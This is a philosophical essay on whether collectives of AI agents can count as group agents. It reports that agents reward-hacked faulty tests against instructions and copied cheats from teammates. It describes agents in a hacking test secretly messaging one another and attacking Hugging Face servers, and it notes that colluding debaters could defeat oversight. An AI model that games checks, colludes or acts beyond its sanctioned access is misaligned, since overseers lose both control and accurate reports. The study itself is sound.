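A single AI system with goals of its own would already prove singularists wrong, since it isn't a person. Group agency among AI systems further requires that a collective of them can be an agent in addition to its members. This doesn't require supervenience to fail. Even the improved panel, which notices crashes, would depend entirely on its reviewers, files and software, and on what it received from outside.

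Group agency also does not require a force that overrides the members. When the panel holds back an update that Reviewer 2 approved, Reviewer 2 was outvoted, but its judgment still came from its own weights and what it had read. For a social law to override it in Pettit's sense, the law would have to make it reject an update when everything in its weights, prompt and inputs led it to approve. Such a law could not affect a language model's output, which is calculated from exactly these things and some random numbers. An engineer could alter the reviewer's vote afterwards, but that would be tampering by an individual. Pettit had to defend individualism about people by appealing to parsimony and the lack of contrary data, whereas engineers can check an AI system's calculation.

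Holism is harder to apply, because AI systems depend on others in several ways. A language model learns from text that vast numbers of people have written, and it would not exist if they had never talked to one another. This dependence looks causal, since a model that got the same weights by luck would give the same answers. A holist might reply that the model's words mean what they do only because people use them in certain ways, so its thinking also depends on people non-causally. Even then, its thinking wouldn't depend on the other reviewers, since Reviewer 1 can judge an update before the company has installed the other two.

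So if the reviewers can think, they are much like the islanders. Other AI systems might be more like Nora and Omar, able to follow rules only by correcting one another. A group agent could be made up of either kind.

Some philosophers doubt that language models are agents at all, let alone thinkers. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes the view of enactivists, who base agency on how living things organise themselves. On their account, an agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings, has norms that come from what keeps it in existence, and actively regulates its exchanges with the environment. Two enactivists, Barandiaran and Almendros, conclude that current language models are not agents.

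Suppose they are right about the members. The collective as a whole might still meet List's conditions for agency, just as a brain can think although no neuron does. But it would be odd to call the result a *group* agent. It would be one agent with complicated parts, and a singularist who had already accepted artificial agents would have no new reason to worry. So a collective can be an agent without having members that are agents, but it needs such members if it is to show that groups can be agents. The members don't have to follow rules in Pettit's demanding sense. It would be enough for each reviewer to represent the code and act on a goal, which even a trained pigeon does in its own way. (An enactivist would presumably reject the collective as well, since a panel of reviewers doesn't keep itself in existence either.)

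### A formal test

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, worry that several simple AI systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has. In their behavioural test, we try to replace a detailed model of the members with a simpler one in which the whole group is one rational agent. If the simpler model still gives the right results when we intervene in the system, the group counts as a collective agent.

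In their framework, a part of a system is an agent with a certain goal if, however the rest of the system works, it responds in the way that best serves that goal. This makes everything an agent in a trivial sense, because we can always invent a goal that any behaviour would satisfy. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if it would behave differently in some circumstances. To compare the two models, we need one translation, τ, for what happens in them, and another, ω, for the changes that we could make to them. The simple model is a valid *abstraction* of the detailed one if, for every change y that ω covers,

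> what happens in the detailed model after change y, translated by τ = what happens in the simple model after change ω(y)

In other words, it makes no difference whether we interfere first and simplify afterwards, or simplify first.

They apply this to a common design in machine learning, the *actor-critic* system. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action would bring. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic aims for an accurate one, so neither aims for reward. Suppose the chance of reward is 0.2 in a bad state and 0.8 in a good state. Action A leads to the good state half the time, and action B leads there nine times in ten. An accurate critic makes these predictions:

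> A: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50
>
> B: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74

The actor therefore chooses B. If we swap the chances of reward in the two states, the predictions become 0.50 and 0.26, and the actor chooses A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair acts as a single reward-seeking agent would, whatever numbers we put in.

The pair's choice consists in what the actor and the critic do, so it depends on them constitutively, and the pair also passes the formal test for collective agency. However, engineers already think of an actor-critic system as one agent, so the example probably won't persuade a singularist that *groups* are agents. It does show that a whole can have a goal that its parts lack, which makes the worry about super-agents reasonable.

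Two agents can share a goal and still fail the test. Suppose they each score 1 point if both choose left, 2 points if both choose right, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent making both choices would take the 2 points. But two agents who each respond to what the other is doing can get stuck on left, because neither gains by switching alone. The detailed model then allows two outcomes and the simple model only one, so the abstraction fails. It succeeds if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues think such differences between kinds of rationality may be especially important for AI agents that interact with copies of themselves.

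They also prove that if each member's way of responding to its inputs stays the same however the rest of the system works, and the simple model keeps all the information the members receive, then the group is, in a suitable abstraction, at most a trivial agent. This result applies to the three reviewers. The routing program follows fixed rules, and the reviewers' weights and prompts stay the same unless somebody changes them. If updates began to crash phones, the panel would treat the next update as it had treated earlier ones. So the repair step makes the panel consistent but not an agent, by this test as well as Pettit's.

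The test can also be too easy to pass. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, that voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels of pollution by treating each country as one agent. When the countries adopted the median vote, the errors were 89% smaller than those of a forecast that assumed nothing had changed, but when each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, they were 9% larger. So countries that use the median vote come close to passing. But each country faces only one question, and its citizens' votes on that question determine its answer. Pettit would call such an agent redundant. A group can therefore be very predictable as an agent without posing any challenge to singularism. List similarly says that being interpretable as an agent is evidence of agency, but not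 what agency consists in.

This simulation represented citizens with equations. Jørgensen and colleagues leave it to others to apply the test to language models, and suggest *debate* as one place to start. In debate, a safety method, two AI systems argue against each other to help their overseers find the truth. If the two systems were colluding, they might in effect be one agent, and the method could fail.

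### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for group-level structure among language models playing a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

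Suppose ten agents must guess numbers that add up to 500, and each guesses 40. The total is too low, so they all add 20, which makes it too high. If they keep reacting alike, the total can alternate between too low and too high forever. A single agent in charge of all ten numbers could solve the problem by changing a few of them.

Riedl's main measure compares the group's error with the agents' separate guesses as predictors of the group's next error:

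> I(group's error; next error) − the sum, over all the agents, of I(agent's guess; next error)

Here I stands for *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If the result is positive, we can learn more about the next round from the total than by adding up what we learn from each guess separately. Riedl calls this *synergy*. For example, whether two coins show the same face depends entirely on the coins, but if we toss them fairly, we can't learn anything about whether they match by looking at only one.

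Riedl ran 200 groups of agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with each of three prompts. One prompt just explained the game. Another gave each agent a persona with a job and a personality. The third combined personas with an instruction to think about what other agents might do. After corrections for bias, the typical group showed synergy with all three prompts, but this evidence comes from pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of groups gave a statistically significant result individually, no more than we would expect by chance. A different measure, of how well any three agents' guesses jointly predict the next error, was clearly positive only with the third prompt. Agents with that prompt also took on more distinct roles, but their groups did not succeed significantly more often than the others.

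*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the experiment to show how researchers can check the common claim that a team of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts. The experiment does check one version of that claim. Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, it also establishes that the wording of a prompt causally influences how a group coordinates. It doesn't show that any agent's capacity to think depends on the others, and it doesn't establish group agency. The group's error is the total of the guesses minus the target, so the guesses determine it by simple arithmetic. Every agent already had the group's goal in its instructions. Riedl regards synergy as a structural property and warns against treating it as a sign of sophisticated cognition.

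### Cheating that spreads

The clearest evidence that AI agents influence one another comes from experiments on *reward hacking*, or cheating to pass an automated check. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The problems came with instructions not to write code specially to pass a test, and to stop and explain if the agents couldn't complete the task.

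In one experiment, Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Each network included one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. By the final round, 30% of the other agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where the honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the rest.

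That gap alone doesn't prove that the neighbours made the difference. If some problems are easier to cheat on than others, an agent given one of them is more likely both to cheat and to have neighbours who cheat. Vaid's other experiments avoid this difficulty by changing only what agents see in a team's shared record. Adding one cheat labelled "accepted" raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the model used in the networks, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

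These experiments show causal influence and why the supervenience base must include more than the weights. The agents in the different conditions had the same weights and worked under the same rule against cheating. The conditions differed in a label that a program had automatically written to a file. In one experiment, adding a one-line notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

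Nothing overrode the agents' own processing. They read that the team had accepted a cheat, and often wrote in their reasoning that this was why they copied it. Vaid points out that such reasoning can leave out the real causes of what a model does, and relies more on the fact that changing the label changed the behaviour.

The results don't give holists much support either. Several of the experiments had no live teammates. Vaid had put code from an agent in an earlier experiment into the record, and agents responded to it as though colleagues had written it. The appearance of others was enough to produce this response, as it would be for a brain in a vat.

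Cheating that spreads from neighbour to neighbour is not a group agent's policy. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, Vaid had an AI reviewer check the code, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and of the 172 agents who then saw it, 59 cheated. A group agent that judged code to be cheating would need some way to act on that judgment, such as removing the code from the record. Vaid proposes testing whether this would stop the spread.

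### The message board

The best candidate so far for a group agent made up of AI systems arose by accident. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages. According to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, considers what kind of thing these agents had formed.

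The agents developed conventions, such as writing HOLD or VETO to stop others from interfering with a piece of work. Coordinators assigned tasks and passed their files on to successors. Some agents risked ending their own runs to learn something useful to the others. One wrote "We should obey collective", then asked for a delay, and decided to keep its promise after another agent reminded it.

The collective had several features of a group agent. Its shared files held information that outlasted the agents who had gathered it, and later agents took up conventions that earlier ones had started. Agents treated the collective's instructions as reasons, but some disobeyed, so this is not collectivism in Pettit's sense. Grinbaum describes the result as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The collective's membership kept changing. It also had several coordinators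 and no unified procedure for making decisions, so nothing ensured that the agents would notice and resolve conflicts between the commitments they had made as a group.

Grinbaum also describes a loop in which the agents' messages produce a social order, which then gives the agents reasons to act. The first half of the loop is constitutive, because the order consists of what the agents write and do. The group therefore depends on its members, as any individualist would expect. But Pettit's holism is about individuals depending on one another in order to think, and nothing in the incident suggests that these agents did.

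The evidence also comes from a single incident, and the investigators had so many transcripts that they used AI systems to help select what to read. Grinbaum warns that people make sense of such records by turning thousands of small actions into a story about one character, as journalists did when they wrote of a "hive mind". Applying List's argument for group agents would require showing that treating the agents as a single agent explains what they did better than following the coordinators and their messages does, and Grinbaum doesn't try to show this.

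Even if someone showed that a collective of AI systems was a group agent, that wouldn't settle who was to blame for what it did. List holds that moral agency requires more than acting on goals, and that the people who design, authorise or operate an AI system can be responsible for what it does. Grinbaum worries that calling the agents a rogue collective will draw attention away from those people.
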